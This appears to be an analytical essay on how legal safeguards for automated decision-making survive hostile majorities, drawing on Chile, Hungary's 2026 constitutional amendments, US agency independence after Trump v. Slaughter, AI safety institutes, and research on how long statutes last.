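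The ruling showed that judges could use a broad constitutional principle against a particular company within two years of the principle's adoption. But it was a weak test against powerful opponents, because the claimant was one of the amendment's main supporters, the defendant was a foreign company, and the government had little reason to resist the order.

The amendment's wording could also cover AI, because it refers to technological development in general. But a requirement that technology "serve people" is much less clear than a term limit. A government that automated its benefit decisions could argue that this serves people by paying them sooner, and a sympathetic court might agree. A clause allowing only a human judge to send someone to prison would leave less room for argument, although a judge could still approve whatever the software recommended.

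Chileans have also voted twice on whether to replace the constitution that contains the amendment, which is the one adopted in 1980 under the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet. They rejected both drafts, in September 2022 and December 2023, after campaigns that had little to do with brain data. If either draft had passed, the 2021 protection would have survived only to the extent that the new drafters had included it.

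## How much protection does a supermajority requirement give?

Some constitutions require a supermajority for amendments and also for some ordinary laws, such as those on elections or education. Under a two-thirds requirement, any group with more than a third of the seats can block a change, so a safeguard's supporters can prevent its repeal as long as they hold that many seats.

### The range of policies that nobody can change

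A supermajority requirement widens the range of policies that stay in place because no sufficiently large majority agrees on which way to move them. Keith Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), called this range the "gridlock interval" in the US Congress. George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), applied similar reasoning to political systems in general. The range also grows when the people who must agree to a decision are further apart in their preferences.

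Suppose the members of a chamber hold views spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean leaving more public decisions to machines. Each member votes for whichever option is closer to her own view, and the law stands at 5. Half the members want a higher number and half a lower one, so nothing changes. Then an election shifts views across the chamber up by half a point, and 55% of members want more automation than the law allows. That is enough to change the law under simple majority rule but not under a three-fifths rule. A three-fifths rule protects the law until views have shifted by more than 1 point, and a two-thirds rule protects it until they have shifted by more than 1.67.

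| Votes needed | Laws the original chamber can't change | Shift beyond which a law at 5 can change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 only | 0 |
| Three fifths | 4 to 6 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 3.33 to 6.67 | 1.67 |
| Three quarters | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 |

A two-thirds rule gives little protection against a landslide. If every member moves up by 3 points, the median member, who has half the chamber on either side, wants 8. Two thirds of the members now stand above 6.33. A member at 6.33 is as far from the existing law at 5 as from 7.67, so a two-thirds majority will accept any new law up to 7.67, which is nearly everything the median member wants. If the next election returns all the members to their original positions, then by the same reasoning they can bring the law back down only to 5.67. Most of them would prefer a lower number, but the two-thirds rule now protects part of the change made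 after the landslide.

Real legislators mostly vote with their parties, so the change is usually more abrupt. A two-thirds rule protects a safeguard until one party or coalition wins two thirds of the seats, and then may not protect it at all.

### Can a majority impose the rule on its successors?

In most countries, a majority can't protect its own law by writing into it that only two thirds can repeal it, unless the constitution allows this. A later legislature has the same authority as the earlier one and a more recent mandate. On the traditional British view, Parliament can't bind its successors, so a later Act passed by simple majority overrides an earlier one. The US Supreme Court similarly said in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature can't reduce the powers of the next.

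Under a British statute passed in 2011, the House of Commons could call an early election only if two thirds of all MPs agreed, except after a vote of no confidence. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government fell short of that number. The next day it introduced a short bill that set an election date and needed only a simple majority. The bill passed by 438 votes to 20, which would also have met the two-thirds threshold.

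Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed the American ban in "Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal" (2002). They found no good basis for it in the Constitution's text or structure. Legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money, signing contracts and building things that are expensive to undo, and Posner and Vermeule saw no reason to treat a two-thirds clause differently. Such a clause could also help a government make promises that others would believe.

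The law professors John C. Roberts (not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied that this would let a temporary majority protect its programme from the voters who later removed that majority from office. The comparison with debts and building projects also has a weakness, because a later majority can pay to replace gravel paths it dislikes, but a valid two-thirds clause would stop a smaller majority from repealing the law, however much it was willing to pay.

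John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a position between the two. They thought supermajority rules could be useful, but that entrenching a law should take as many votes as repealing it. Otherwise 51% of one legislature could pass a law that 65% of the next couldn't repeal. New Zealand's parliament has a similar principle in its own rules. In November 2022 the governing Labour Party and the Greens, who together held just over 60% of the seats, voted to add a clause to a water bill that would have required a 60% vote for any future privatisation. Although the clause met the equal-votes standard, constitutional lawyers protested that it entrenched one side of an ordinary policy dispute, and the government removed it within weeks.

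A chamber can also adopt a supermajority requirement as a procedural rule, but a majority can then drop it. In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, which lets 41 of them block a bill by filibuster. The Senate's written rules require more votes still to end debate on a change to the rules themselves. In November 2013 Democrats avoided that requirement by leaving the text unchanged. Their leader claimed that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations, the presiding officer ruled against him, and senators overturned the ruling by 52 votes to 48. Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, also with 52 votes.

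Both parties kept the filibuster for ordinary bills on those occasions. One explanation, from de Figueiredo's first game, is that senators who expect to be in the minority again have a reason to keep the rule. A safeguard that relied on the filibuster would therefore depend on the majority continuing to see a reason to keep it.

### Hungary's cardinal laws

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in 2010 and adopted a new constitution the following year. It then made heavy use of cardinal laws, which only two thirds of the members present can pass or change. The constitution itself imposed this requirement, so a simple majority couldn't remove it. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) counts about 35 areas that the constitution reserved for such laws, including parts of family and tax policy. A party could have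 won an election on those issues with an ordinary majority and still been unable to change the law.

Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms, such as 12 years for Constitutional Court judges. According to *The Strasbourg Court Meets Abusive Constitutionalism* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2017), Orbán enlarged and packed the Constitutional Court, then used a constitutional amendment to oust the president of the Supreme Court, András Baka. A small Budget Council could veto the state budget, and Hungary's president could dissolve parliament if it had no budget by the end of March. Together, Fidesz's appointees might have been able to force a hostile government into an early election.

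Shortly before Hungary's April 2026 election, *“Câmpul minat” pregătit de Viktor Orban dacă pierde alegerile*, a Romanian broadcaster's report relaying a Politico analysis, said the opposition was unlikely to win a two-thirds majority. It predicted that without one, the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, would find it almost impossible to govern.

Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. It won them with 54% of the vote because Hungary's electoral system gives the winner a large bonus, as Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*. Fidesz had won 68% of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2022. If seats had matched votes in 2026, Tisza would have had about 107, well short of the 133 it needed.

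Tisza's first change, which parliament passed in June by 135 votes to 50 with six abstentions, barred anyone who had served eight years as prime minister from holding the office again (Bayer, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, 2026). This excluded Orbán, who had served 20 years. On July 13, parliament passed a much larger package, the 17th Amendment, by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session (bne IntelliNews, *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*, 2026).

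The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the previous parliament had elected in 2024. It abolished the Budget Council's veto and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the court's 15 judges, including its president. It also removed taxation, public finances, state assets and sales of farmland from the matters reserved for cardinal laws. CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), a law firm's summary, also lists the basic rules of the pension system and the institutional framework for freedom of information among the matters removed.

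Sulyok had tried to use the remaining checks by asking the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term early, but seven judges withdrew because of conflicts of interest and the court's president took the case off the agenda. Sulyok signed the amendment under protest on July 18. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* explains that refusing would have let parliament impeach him and a temporary president sign instead.

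The same 133 votes could remove both cardinal laws and long appointments, although the two had looked like separate layers of protection. These safeguards would probably have obstructed a government with 120 seats on many issues, but Tisza had 141 and dismantled much of the system within three months of taking office.

### Was Tisza right to use its two-thirds majority?

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), a statement issued before the vote, accepted that the government had a mandate to undo the damage of the Fidesz years. But it objected that the public had only five days to comment, and that the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process. The constitution already provided for impeachment. The new retirement age also resembled a 2011 Fidesz measure that forced out senior judges by lowering their retirement age to 62. The EU's highest court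 found that measure unlawful.

Nóra Chronowski defended President Sulyok's removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She argued that he had signed earlier attacks on basic rights without comment and objected only when his own job was at risk. In her view the measure was acceptable because it was exceptional, had a clear purpose, and was part of a transition toward a new constitution. Impeachment was hardly a realistic alternative, since the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen, would have decided the case.

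In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, argued that the amendment went too far in some ways and not far enough in others. They thought Sulyok's removal could be justified but that the government had barely tried to justify it. They would have ended the terms of every Constitutional Court judge chosen without meaningful opposition involvement, a more consistent test than age. They objected most strongly to a new 12-year limit for members of parliament, which will keep 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again, while Tisza's members are nearly all newcomers.

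In August, parliament elected Baka, the judge whom Fidesz ousted in 2011, as the new president by 140 votes to 6. He supported restoring democratic institutions and prosecuting past abuses, but AP (2026) reports that he also warned against "revenge". In the same speech, he said that a constitution made only by the current majority would repeat the mistake Hungary was trying to correct.

Gizińska worries about the precedent, since any later government with two thirds of the seats could remove officials in the same way. That concern is reasonable, but Fidesz had already set the precedent by removing Baka. A party that has seen its opponents do this has little reason to expect them to show restraint the next time.

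For someone designing safeguards, the freedom of information change is the most worrying. The public needs such rules to find out how an agency makes its decisions, with or without AI. Tisza had not said it wanted to weaken them, but when it removed Fidesz's protections, it allowed any future simple majority to change the institutional framework for freedom of information. It also created new two-thirds requirements for things it valued. Two thirds of parliament must elect the head of its new office for recovering stolen public assets, and a cardinal law will govern how the office works.

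On December 4 Magyar opened a public consultation on how to write the new constitution. 444's *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (2026) describes a proposed 40-member body to help prepare the constitution. The governing party would name ten members, the parliamentary opposition six, and smaller parties, civil society groups, legal institutions and academics the rest. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and has promised a referendum.

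Tisza could legally adopt the constitution with its own votes, so the referendum is a restraint it chose and could abandon. The referendum may be hard to win. Magyar Nemzet's *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026), an article in a Fidesz-leaning daily, notes that at least half of the country's 8.1 million voters must cast valid votes. Tisza received 3.3 million votes in April, so an opposition boycott could defeat the constitution even if nearly everyone who voted supported it.

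### Why did Chile's special majorities last longer?

Chile's 1980 constitution, which came into force under Pinochet, required special majorities for "organic constitutional laws" on matters such as education, elections, the central bank and the armed forces. After a reform in 1989, changing one of these laws needed the votes of four sevenths of the members of each chamber, or about 57%, a lower threshold than Hungary's. Pinochet's government passed several of these laws in its last months, and published its education law on March 10, 1990, the day before he handed over power.

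Chile's new democratic governments didn't replace the education law until 2009, after large student protests. The electoral system lasted until 2015, and the four-sevenths requirement itself until January 2023. That 57% threshold had protected Pinochet's laws for decades, whereas Fidesz's two-thirds threshold stopped protecting its laws within months of the party's defeat in 2026.

The electoral systems explain much of the difference. Under Pinochet's system each district elected two members, and a list took both seats only if it won twice as many votes as the runner-up, so a coalition with just over a third of the vote could win one of the two seats. The Senate also had nine appointed members, who left the centre-left coalition without even a simple majority after it won 22 of the 38 elected seats in 1989. Chile didn't abolish the appointed seats until 2005.

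In the model's terms, Chilean voters could move a long way without moving their legislature very far. Hungary's electoral system had the opposite effect, turning a modest majority of voters into a very large majority of seats. Fidesz had benefited from this for years. Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026) notes that the party governed with two thirds of the seats for 14 years in all, so the cardinal laws had rarely restrained it. But any party that could beat Fidesz could gain the same advantage in seats.

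The two cases also differed in other ways. Pinochet remained commander of the army until 1998, which gave Chile's first elected governments a reason to be cautious, and the Chilean right stayed strong enough to bargain over each reform. Two cases can't show how much each of these differences mattered. But even a bolder Chilean government would have lacked the votes it needed, while Tisza had more than enough.

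The size of a supermajority requirement is therefore a poor measure of how well it would protect, say, a right to a human decision. How often one party can reach it matters more, and that depends on how the electoral system turns votes into seats. Hungary may soon change its electoral system too. Tisza said in July that it wanted to make a constitutional majority harder to win, and Magyar said in December that new electoral rules would apply at the next election. If those rules bring parties' shares of seats closer to their shares of votes, a two-thirds requirement in the new constitution would be much harder to meet than the one Tisza has just met, including for a government that needed to correct one of Tisza's mistakes.

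## Can an independent agency outlast a hostile government?

Lawmakers who set up an independent agency give a task to officials whom the next government can't easily replace, as Fidesz did with its long appointments. For example, a commission whose members can be removed only for misconduct might check that people still make the final decision on benefit claims.

A hostile government can close an independent agency, or keep it open and change what it does. Most research on how long agencies last covers only closures, but an agency works as a safeguard only if it keeps doing its job.

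### The parts of independence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was long the standard model for an independent agency. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners serving staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them from the same party. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FTC can write rules, investigate companies and take them to court. Some other agencies also have their own source of money.

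| Part | What it makes harder | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | Firing members over policy | Allege misconduct, or persuade judges to strike the protection down |
| Staggered terms | Replacing the whole board after one election | Wait, or leave seats empty |
| Party balance | Filling every seat from one party | Choose sympathetic members of the other party, or appoint nobody from it |
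| Own budget | Starving the agency through the annual budget | Appoint a head who asks for less |
| Own legal powers | Blocking rules and lawsuits from a ministry | Appoint people who won't use the powers |

How long staggered terms keep a new president from appointing a majority depends on the number of seats and the length of each term. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If nobody left early, a president wouldn't appoint a majority until well into a second term. At the FTC, an average of nearly three of the five terms end every four years, so a president could often appoint a majority before the next election.

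### Do insulated agencies last longer?

Government agencies close more often than political scientists long assumed. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of that period. That is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, although Lewis's article gives 62%. In 1976, Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had closed, which seemed to confirm that agencies almost never close, but his method left out any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

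Lewis counted an agency as closed if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if some of its staff and duties continued elsewhere, but not if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, it gave the remaining work to a new transport board. The closure rate therefore greatly overstates how many tasks government gave up.

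Using 6,550 yearly observations, Lewis estimated that an agency was more likely to close in a given year when its opponents had gained power. He measured this shift in power partly by whether the House of Representatives or the presidency had changed party since the agency began, and he controlled for unemployment, war and the agency's size. Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers similarly tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, whether or not those agencies had met their targets, although financial autonomy gave some protection.

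Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that US agencies insulated from the president lasted significantly longer than others. A new majority that can close an agency by law can also remove its insulation by law, but Lewis argues that Congress has a reason to leave such agencies alone. Their decisions stay closer to what Congress wants because the president has less influence over them. Fixed terms limit the president's power to dismiss people, party balance limits his choice of appointees, and exemption from White House budget review limits his control of money.

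That explanation is plausible, but Congress doesn't choose at random which agencies to insulate. It may insulate the ones it cares about most, and those might have lasted longer anyway.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and Lewis argue that, contrary to common belief, an agency's risk of being closed shouldn't simply decline with age, because politicians close an agency only after learning about it. Data on the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 support them, so a new agency may face more danger after a few years than at the start. Agencies were safer when the government had a large deficit, perhaps because closing one costs money, and when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency.

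None of these studies measures whether an agency stayed independent. The FTC, which still exists, would count as a survivor.

### How the FTC lost its protection

In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse either of misconduct. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution allowed him to remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says he dismissed dozens of officials with similar protection from removal without cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that they included Democratic members of the commissions on workplace discrimination and product safety.

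Slaughter seemed to have a strong case. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the same protection at the same agency. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired, without giving a cause, William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner chosen by his predecessor. Humphrey died soon afterwards and his estate sued for his pay. The justices ruled for the estate because they thought the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and used none of the president's executive power.

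A district court relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to order Slaughter's reinstatement. The Supreme Court then let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. In his view, officials who carry out the law are using the president's power, so the president must be free to dismiss them. Voters then know whom to blame for what those officials do. Roberts cited the first Congress, which in 1789 accepted that a president could remove department heads without anyone's consent. He also argued that the FTC plainly does executive work, since it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. The Court had already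 rejected the idea that such work was only partly executive.

Slaughter objected that Congress had spent ninety years creating agencies in reliance on the 1935 decision. Roberts replied that insulating an agency from the president often just makes it more dependent on Congress, which he treated as a reason not to protect such agencies. Lewis had said much the same about Congress in explaining why insulated agencies last, and support there probably helped to keep them open.

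Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution's silence on removal left Congress and the president to settle the matter, and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted these agencies. She also explained that the other parts of independence fail without removal protection, because a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party and can end a fixed term at any time. By the time of the ruling, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

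Roberts's history is open to dispute. *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, accuses him of choosing evidence selectively and playing down its ambiguity. But the ruling binds lower courts either way, and Congress can't reverse a constitutional decision with an ordinary law.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but pointed out a danger. Congress gave these agencies broad powers by simple majority, expecting them to be independent. If it now tries to take the powers back, the president will probably veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. An agency that loses its independence but keeps its powers could leave people worse off than if it had never existed, because a president could use those powers against the people Congress wanted to protect.

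The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, though similar commissions will probably lose their protection too. The justices left open whether Congress can protect members of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and didn't directly address lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that they also didn't say whether the agencies' past decisions remain valid. Another firm, Gibson Dunn, expects policy to change more from one administration to the next (*Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that parts of the opinion were "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees.

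### Why did the Federal Reserve keep its protection?

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. No president before him had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

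The Court held that the president had to explain the evidence to Cook and let her respond before removing her. It said "cause" required a substantial reason, judged partly by how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it related to her job. It also upheld the law protecting governors. But it didn't decide whether the allegation was true, so Trump may still be able to remove her after a proper hearing.

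Roberts wrote this opinion too, and distinguished the Fed mainly by its history. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791, and a later Congress chartered another in 1816. Private shareholders chose all of the first bank's directors and 20 of the second's 25, so presidents had little control over either bank. Congress doesn't control the budget of today's Fed, and the Fed's privately owned regional banks help set monetary policy.

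The distinction is not very convincing. The Fed writes and enforces rules for banks, which looks like executive work under the definition Roberts applied to the FTC. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire* (2025) reports that when the Court drew the same distinction in a 2025 order, Kagan objected that the Fed's independence rested on the same foundations as other agencies' independence. She still joined the majority in Cook's case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

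The Fed's economic importance may have helped it as much as its history. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about its independence could cause turmoil in the US and world economies. Investors can sell bonds within minutes of a threat to the Fed, but they have much less reason to react when a president fires a product safety commissioner. This fits Levinson's argument that institutions last when powerful people need them, although Roberts didn't rest his opinion on it.

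Even that support has limits. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States. He won re-election easily, and after the charter expired the country went almost eighty years without a central bank.

### Defeating an agency without changing its law

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress could still limit a president's control. Congress could take powers away from an agency or divide them among several, and the Senate could refuse to confirm nominees. Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present (a quorum) or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. If a five-member commission needed four votes, the three members from the president's party couldn't act alone. The president could fire the other two, but then the commission couldn't act at all.

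These rules would help against a president who wants to misuse an agency, but not against one who wants the agency to do nothing. They could even help him, since the Congressional Research Service acknowledges that they might stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

Vacancies have already left two US agencies without a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between private employers and unions, had only two members for more than two years from 2008 but continued to decide cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the board had needed three, which put nearly 600 decisions in doubt. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of appeals were still waiting when new members arrived.

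An agency's own budget offers less protection if the government chooses the person who spends it. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that it wouldn't depend on annual votes. In 2020, another Supreme Court decision ended the director's protection from being fired. In February 2025, Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

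Loyal appointees can do similar damage less visibly by opening fewer investigations or settling cases for small penalties. Removal protection would then keep them in office after the government that chose them had lost an election. A government can also abolish a post and create a similar one for someone else. Hungary did this with its data protection supervisor, and the EU's highest court later found the move unlawful.

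### Central banks outside the United States

Central banks provide some of the best evidence from other countries, because economists have studied both their laws and the careers of their governors. In "Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the rate at which governors lost their jobs was a better predictor of inflation. Turnover could be a cause or a result of inflation, since a government might fire a governor because inflation is already high. But the finding suggests that a protective law does little where governments often replace the people it covers.

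Carola Binder's "Political Pressure on Central Banks" (2021) covers 118 central banks from 2010 onwards, using reports by country analysts. On average about a tenth of the banks were facing political pressure, nearly always to keep interest rates low. Analysts probably miss pressure that governments apply in private, so the true share may be higher.

A determined president can quickly take control of a central bank without abolishing it, as happened in Turkey. The bank had been legally independent since 2001, but in 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used new powers to change the rules for appointing governors. He replaced three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, mostly after disagreements about interest rates. The bank then cut rates as prices rose, and official annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Global energy prices contributed, but few other large economies had inflation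 near that level. The bank reversed its policy after Erdoğan won re-election in 2023 and appointed officials who raised rates sharply.

### What protects AI oversight bodies?

The best-known government AI institutes have much weaker legal protection than the FTC had. The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It grew out of an executive order by President Joe Biden and had no statute of its own. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission that included opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center kept the job of testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

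Britain's AI Safety Institute also began in 2023, as part of a government department. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it toward national security and crime. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Neither country's legislature had to vote on these changes. By Lewis's definition both institutes survived, because they stayed where they were. But anyone who relied on the British institute to study bias in automated decisions would have lost that protection.

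Both governments may have kept their institutes because they wanted the technical expertise. If so, work on security threats is less likely to be cut than work that mainly protects people from the government, such as checking whether officials still review automated decisions.

The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis but isn't independent of the European Commission, which set it up by its own decision in January 2024 within its digital policy department. The EU's AI Act empowers the Commission to supervise general-purpose AI models, and the Office does this on its behalf. A hostile national government can't dismiss the Office's staff or repeal the Act alone. But the Commission also promotes European industry, and it could reorganise the Office or give its staff other priorities without changing the Act. The Act sets a stricter rule for member states, whose own regulators must act independently.

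A new American AI regulator with the FTC's powers would almost certainly have leaders whom the president could fire, whatever the statute said. The Fed's exception wouldn't help much, because it relies on a precedent from the 1790s that AI regulation lacks. Congress might have more freedom to protect an office that only investigates and reports to it, since Roberts distinguished such work from enforcement. Congress created an office of that kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they stopped funding the office and it closed the next year, although the law that created it remained in force.

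American states have another option, because the ruling on the FTC concerns only federal officials. California's voters created a privacy agency in 2020. The governor chooses two of its five board members, and the attorney general, a Senate committee and the speaker of the Assembly choose one each, so no single politician can pick a majority. In 2025 the agency completed rules that let people opt out of some important automated decisions or, in certain cases, appeal to a person instead. But the agency still faced political pressure, and it narrowed the rules after businesses and the governor objected.

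## How long do ordinary statutes last, and what do defaults add?

Ordinary laws have none of the protections described so far. Most AI safeguards are ordinary laws or something weaker, such as an executive order or a company's promise.

### What makes repeal more likely?

Like agencies, government programmes end or change more often than people tend to assume. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the 2,059 US federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a University of Chicago news item about the research, reports that programmes were often cut, altered or closed, and more often when control of Congress switched parties. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a programme in this study had a 4 to 5% chance of ending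 or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two fifths would end or change within a decade.

Many of these programmes were small. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 repeals of major laws between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. No official list of repeals exists, so they searched old newspapers and reference works. They then estimated the repeal hazard, the chance that Congress repeals a surviving law in a given period.

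They found that the majority party had the largest effect on repeal, which was most likely when that party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. Repeal was also more likely after the coalition that passed a law had lost seats, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart in their views. Tax laws were especially vulnerable, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

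Ragusa and Birkhead's *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking* (2015), a summary of their own study, uses the example of the Republicans of 1995, who had just won both houses after being called a permanent minority. In those conditions, a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity raised the probability of repeal by 208%, so a law with a 2% chance of repeal would have had about a 6% chance. Greater unity made no difference if a party had controlled both houses for the previous ten years, presumably because it had already repealed the laws it most disliked.

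Ragusa had earlier studied landmark laws from 1951 to 2006. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010) reports that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then fell steadily. He counted a law as repealed if Congress removed at least one major provision, according to the political science blog Good Authority, so most of the law might still have been in force. The risk to constitutions also peaks at around ten years. This may be a coincidence, but opponents of an American law often need several elections to win control of both houses of Congress and the presidency.

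Congress can also change a law without repealing it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress amended laws sooner if it had passed them under divided government or when the House and Senate disagreed strongly. This goes against the common advice to seek bipartisan compromise to make a law last. Maltzman and Shipan think a united coalition can better protect its policy from later changes when it writes the law. However, their measure counts amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it. A compromise that Congress revises every few years might still be safer from repeal than a law that one party passes alone and the other promises to abolish.

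On this evidence, a safeguard would probably last longest if a united coalition passed it and Congress then stayed divided for a decade. Its supporters can work to build that coalition, but whether Congress stays divided depends on later elections.

### How a law creates its own defenders

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with reforms that eroded. In one that lasted, Congress stopped controlling American air fares and routes in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set them, so the officials who had run the old system were gone within a few years. By then, airlines had reorganised their networks around hub airports, new low-cost carriers had entered the market, and much of the industry had invested in the new system.

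The tax reform of 1986 went differently. Congress removed many tax breaks and used the revenue to lower tax rates. Most taxpayers gained a little, but few would organise to defend a slightly lower rate. The industries that had lost their tax breaks had much more at stake, and the congressional committees that could restore those breaks still existed. Congress created new tax breaks over the following years and raised the top rate in 1990 and 1993.

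Even a law that gives people benefits can lack defenders. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to protect patients from very large bills, but it repealed most of the expansion the following year. Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement* treats this as an exception, since benefit programmes are among the hardest to repeal. One explanation is that better-off pensioners had to pay a new surtax for cover that many already had privately. They noticed the cost before most of the benefits had started.

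The Affordable Care Act of 2010, or Obamacare, is the best-known recent case of a law surviving its opponents. Republicans called more than fifty votes against it, then won the presidency and both houses of Congress. In July 2017 their last repeal bill of that summer failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* attributes the failure mainly to divisions among Republicans. The law had helped to create those divisions by paying states to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer people. Several Republican governors had accepted the money, and repeal would have hurt hospitals and residents in their states. This made the vote harder for Republican senators from those states.

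Other parts of the law had fewer defenders. Scheffler (2024) calls them the law's "ghosts" because Congress or the courts repealed them or cut them back. For example, Congress repealed a public insurance scheme for long-term care in 2013 and a tax on expensive employer health plans in 2019, before either took effect. Scheffler traces some of these losses to a trade-off between getting a law passed and making it last. In 2010 Democrats put off the tax until 2018, partly to satisfy unions whose members had expensive plans. The delay helped them pass the law, but it also gave opponents eight years to repeal the tax before the government had collected or spent any money from it.

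### Who would defend a right to a human decision?

A right to a human decision looks more like the tax reform than the airline reform. A company that makes thousands of automated decisions has to keep paying people to review some of them. Most of the people who benefit, such as wrongly rejected job applicants, will use the right at most once. Like the holders of other individual rights, they would struggle to organise.

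Lawmakers could give some groups a continuing interest in keeping the rule. Unions might defend it if their members carried out the reviews, and companies that had already trained reviewers might defend it so that competitors couldn't avoid the expense. A right to sue could give lawyers an interest too. In 2008 Illinois let people sue companies that collected their fingerprints or face scans without consent, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. This made it worthwhile for lawyers to look for violations, and the law became much better known than similar laws that only officials could enforce. It also drew opposition, and in 2024, after a court decision that could have made companies pay for every scan, the legislature limited damages to one award per person but kept the right to sue.

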